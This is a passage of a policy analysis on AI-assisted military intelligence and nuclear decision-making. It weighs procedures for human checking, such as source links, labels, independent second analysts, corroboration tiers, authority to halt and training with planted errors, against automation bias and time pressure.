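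Critics also fear that AI will shorten deadlines. Some workshop participants thought that rapid AI analysis would encourage leaders to decide faster and so increase the pace of a conflict. This seems plausible, because an adviser who asks for ten minutes appears slow once a commander can get an assessment in one. It is not inevitable, however, because a government could decide in advance to use the time saved for checking. According to the workshop report, governments can also create decision time without AI, for instance by changing doctrine. A country that does not plan to launch before an attack has landed has much less need for a quick answer.

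False certainty could reach nuclear decisions through systems that nobody thinks of as nuclear. A language model might summarise reports on an adversary's conventional forces, and an adviser might use the summary in a briefing for the president without knowing that a model wrote it. Shanahan considers this a more immediate and underestimated danger than automated launch, and the ship report partly supports his view. Amoroso and colleagues add that lawyers have barely examined whether a state has any legal defence if it attacks because it honestly but mistakenly believes it is under attack.

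### Outputs that people can check in time

The workshop's most useful idea is the distinction between AI output that people can validate and use without time pressure, and output that they cannot validate but that is meant to support a rapid decision. Presenters were more worried about the second kind. A forecast of which missile part will wear out is the first kind, because an engineer has time to inspect the part.

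The distinction combines two questions that can have different answers. The first is how long a check takes compared with the time available. A count of rising missiles is urgent, but radar may confirm it before the deadline. Checking an identification of a ship's cargo might take a day during a week-long voyage. The second is whether any check exists. An estimate of an adversary's intentions, such as the score that RYAN was meant to produce, may be impossible to validate even with months to spare, so a distant deadline does not make it safe.

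A single rating of the stakes cannot cover a whole function such as early warning. The workshop report lists early warning among the lower-stakes uses, referring to older software that combines streams of data, while the Federation's policy memo puts AI in early warning among the uses with much higher stakes. A program that displays radar and satellite readings side by side makes checking easier, but one that merges them into a single probability of attack may hide the kind of disagreement between sensors that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

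The distinction also describes only what people could check. Somebody could have checked the ship report by reading the manifest, and the school at Minab by searching the internet. In such cases, requiring that the output be checkable is not enough, and the procedure has to make somebody responsible for checking it.

### Source links and labels

Linking each claim to its source gives reviewers access, the first thing they need. Adding the links takes writers little effort if the software does it. But opening the sources for 20 claims at three minutes each would take a reviewer an hour, so people will often skip it. A sensible procedure would require this check only for the claims on which the action depends. The boarding depended on one claim, the identity of the cargo, so the reviewer could have opened the entry in three minutes and then telephoned a specialist.

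No published trial shows how often analysts open such links. The closest evidence is the Israeli experiment, which did not show that more detailed information made decisions more accurate.

Fortune (2024) describes an older CIA tool that suggests a different design. The software alerted analysts outside working hours to a possible development but omitted the details because they were secret, so analysts had to come in and look at the material. The purpose was security, but a tool that points to a record without interpreting it also leaves the analyst to form the first opinion.

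Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. A label takes seconds to read, but a bare "AI-assisted" label would soon be of little use to readers, since most reports may end up with one. Labels would be more useful if they described what the software had done, because "AI translated the intercept" and "AI identified the cargo" call for different checks. Recording the model and version would also let officials find other reports that the same fault might affect.

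The experiments on machine advice suggest that labels can change how much some people trust a report, but none shows that a label makes people check the report.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want systems to keep a readable record of their reasoning. This would help investigators after a failure, but it is less useful as a check beforehand, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what produced its answer.

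### A second analyst and a second source

A second analyst who starts from the raw records can catch errors that a reader of the finished report cannot. This takes about as long as the first analysis, from an hour to several days, though the delay is shorter if both analysts work at the same time. The second analyst must not see the first analyst's conclusion. If each analyst working alone misses 20% of errors, two working independently would together miss 4%. If the second reads the first's conclusion beforehand and adopts it half the time, they would miss 12%.

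Those percentages are invented, and nobody has published a trial of this arrangement for AI-assisted intelligence. The pathology experiment gives indirect support, since trained experts moved towards a machine's estimate once they had seen it. The method takes too much work to use on every report. It makes most sense for the few reports that could send forces into contact with another country's forces. The two analysts must not rely on the same model.

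Corroboration before forces move has the best historical support. It ended the American missile alarms, and Strategic Air Command afterwards wrote it into its standing instructions. The time it takes varies enormously, from a telephone call to a wait of several hours for a new photograph. For a real and immediate attack, waiting may cost more lives than a false alarm would, so the amount of evidence should depend on what the action risks and whether commanders can undo it. One possible escalation procedure would be:

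| Proposed action | Check required first | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a ship, or move one's own ships out of range | None, but the report goes up marked "unverified" | None |
| Send aircraft or prepare a boarding | A named person has opened the record behind the main claim | Minutes to an hour |
| Board or strike when waiting is safe | A second source of a different kind supports the claim | Hours to days |
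| Shoot at a missile that is minutes away | Whatever comparison of sensors and IFF the time allows | Seconds to minutes |

The procedure in the second row would probably have stopped the operation against the Chinese ship when stopping it would have done the least harm. The procedure in the last row offers much less protection, and no procedure can change that. Crews in that position depend on the quality of their equipment and what they practised beforehand.

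Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose instead that operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle. A rule requiring this should state how much time the reviews will take. If there are four stages before a strike and each review takes ten minutes, 20 people working ten hours a day would need more than three days to review 1,000 targets. If commanders want all 1,000 on the first day, the reviewers will shorten the reviews, even if the rule requires them to be careful.

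### Authority to halt

The June 2026 memorandum makes commanders and heads of agencies accountable for lawful use of AI, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose naming one accountable person for each engagement. Accountability determines who must answer for a mistake afterwards, but it does not give the analyst who spots the mistake the power to stop the aircraft.

Calling a halt takes seconds, but the delay lasts until somebody resolves the doubt. A halt can be limited to one ship, track or target while everything else continues. For slow operations, the procedure could also require confirmation that someone has checked the main claim, and stop the action if none arrives. That default would be dangerous for missile defence, because a crew with a broken radio could not defend itself.

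The evidence that authority to call a halt can matter comes from individual cases, which don't show how often people who have it would use it. Officials with the power to call off the boarding did so. Aboard the Gettysburg, nearly five minutes passed without an order to cease fire, although warnings had arrived. Amoroso and colleagues, citing earlier work, give one reason officers may be reluctant to intervene. An officer who overrules the machine and is wrong takes the blame personally, while one who accepts its advice can blame the machine. Commanders could reduce this imbalance by requiring a short written reason for approvals as well as refusals, and by not punishing halts that turn out to be unnecessary.

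Too many unnecessary halts would also be a problem. If 2% of reports contain a serious error and reviewers halt 10% of all reports, at least four in five halts will be mistaken, even if reviewers catch every error. That many mistaken halts may be acceptable before a boarding that can wait until tomorrow but unacceptable in air defence.

### Training with planted errors

Instructors can put false labels, copied reports and invented cargo entries into exercises and count how many the reviewers catch. These exercises take no time during an operation, but they take hours from working shifts. The Federation's policy memo recommends testing AI systems with people who are tired, distracted or under pressure, which would make the results more relevant to a night watch than those from a classroom test.

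Military reviewers can be tested with planted errors, much as airport security occasionally projects the image of a weapon into an X-ray of a real bag. The main argument for doing so is that serious errors are rare in a good system, so reviewers may go months without practice in finding one. There is no published proof that planted errors improve the review of AI-written intelligence, and measuring a unit's performance would be slow. A unit that caught 24 of 30 planted errors would have a catch rate of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 61% to 92%. At one planted error a week, even that imprecise estimate would take about seven months.

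Planted errors must also stay out of real work. In November 1979, test data reached the live warning screens. Exercises should run on a separate system or, where that is impossible, under a supervisor who withdraws each planted report before it leaves the room. The test must also include accurate reports.

### Extended meaningful human control

In the debate on autonomous weapons, "meaningful human control" means that a person must have real influence over an attack. Amoroso and colleagues want to extend it to decision-support systems through design that suits human abilities, a clear division of responsibility within the command, and training to counter mental habits and institutional pressure.

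Their distinction between inherent and induced time shortages is more helpful than the phrase itself. In nuclear warning, the shortage is inherent because the missile's flight time sets the deadline. In Gaza, according to the officers who spoke to +972, commanders induced it by expecting people to keep up with the machine's output. Commanders can easily remedy an induced shortage by lowering the daily quota of targets or adding reviewers, but training cannot make up for it.

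The concept is incomplete as a test of a real system. Better design could give reviewers access to sources, and a clear division of responsibility could give them authority, but neither guarantees enough time. How many minutes a review takes depends on the procedures a government writes. The evidence for the three measures as a whole is also indirect. It consists of research on automation bias and press reports of the Israeli systems, and no armed force has tested the measures together.

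Amoroso and colleagues would prefer a treaty and, failing that, national doctrine and military manuals. A treaty could establish that human control covers the information behind an attack as well as the order to attack. It would be very hard to verify, because no inspector could see how long another country's analysts spend on a report. A commander, however, can change a manual within weeks and measure whether crews follow it, using the same logs that would record when a reviewer opened the photograph.
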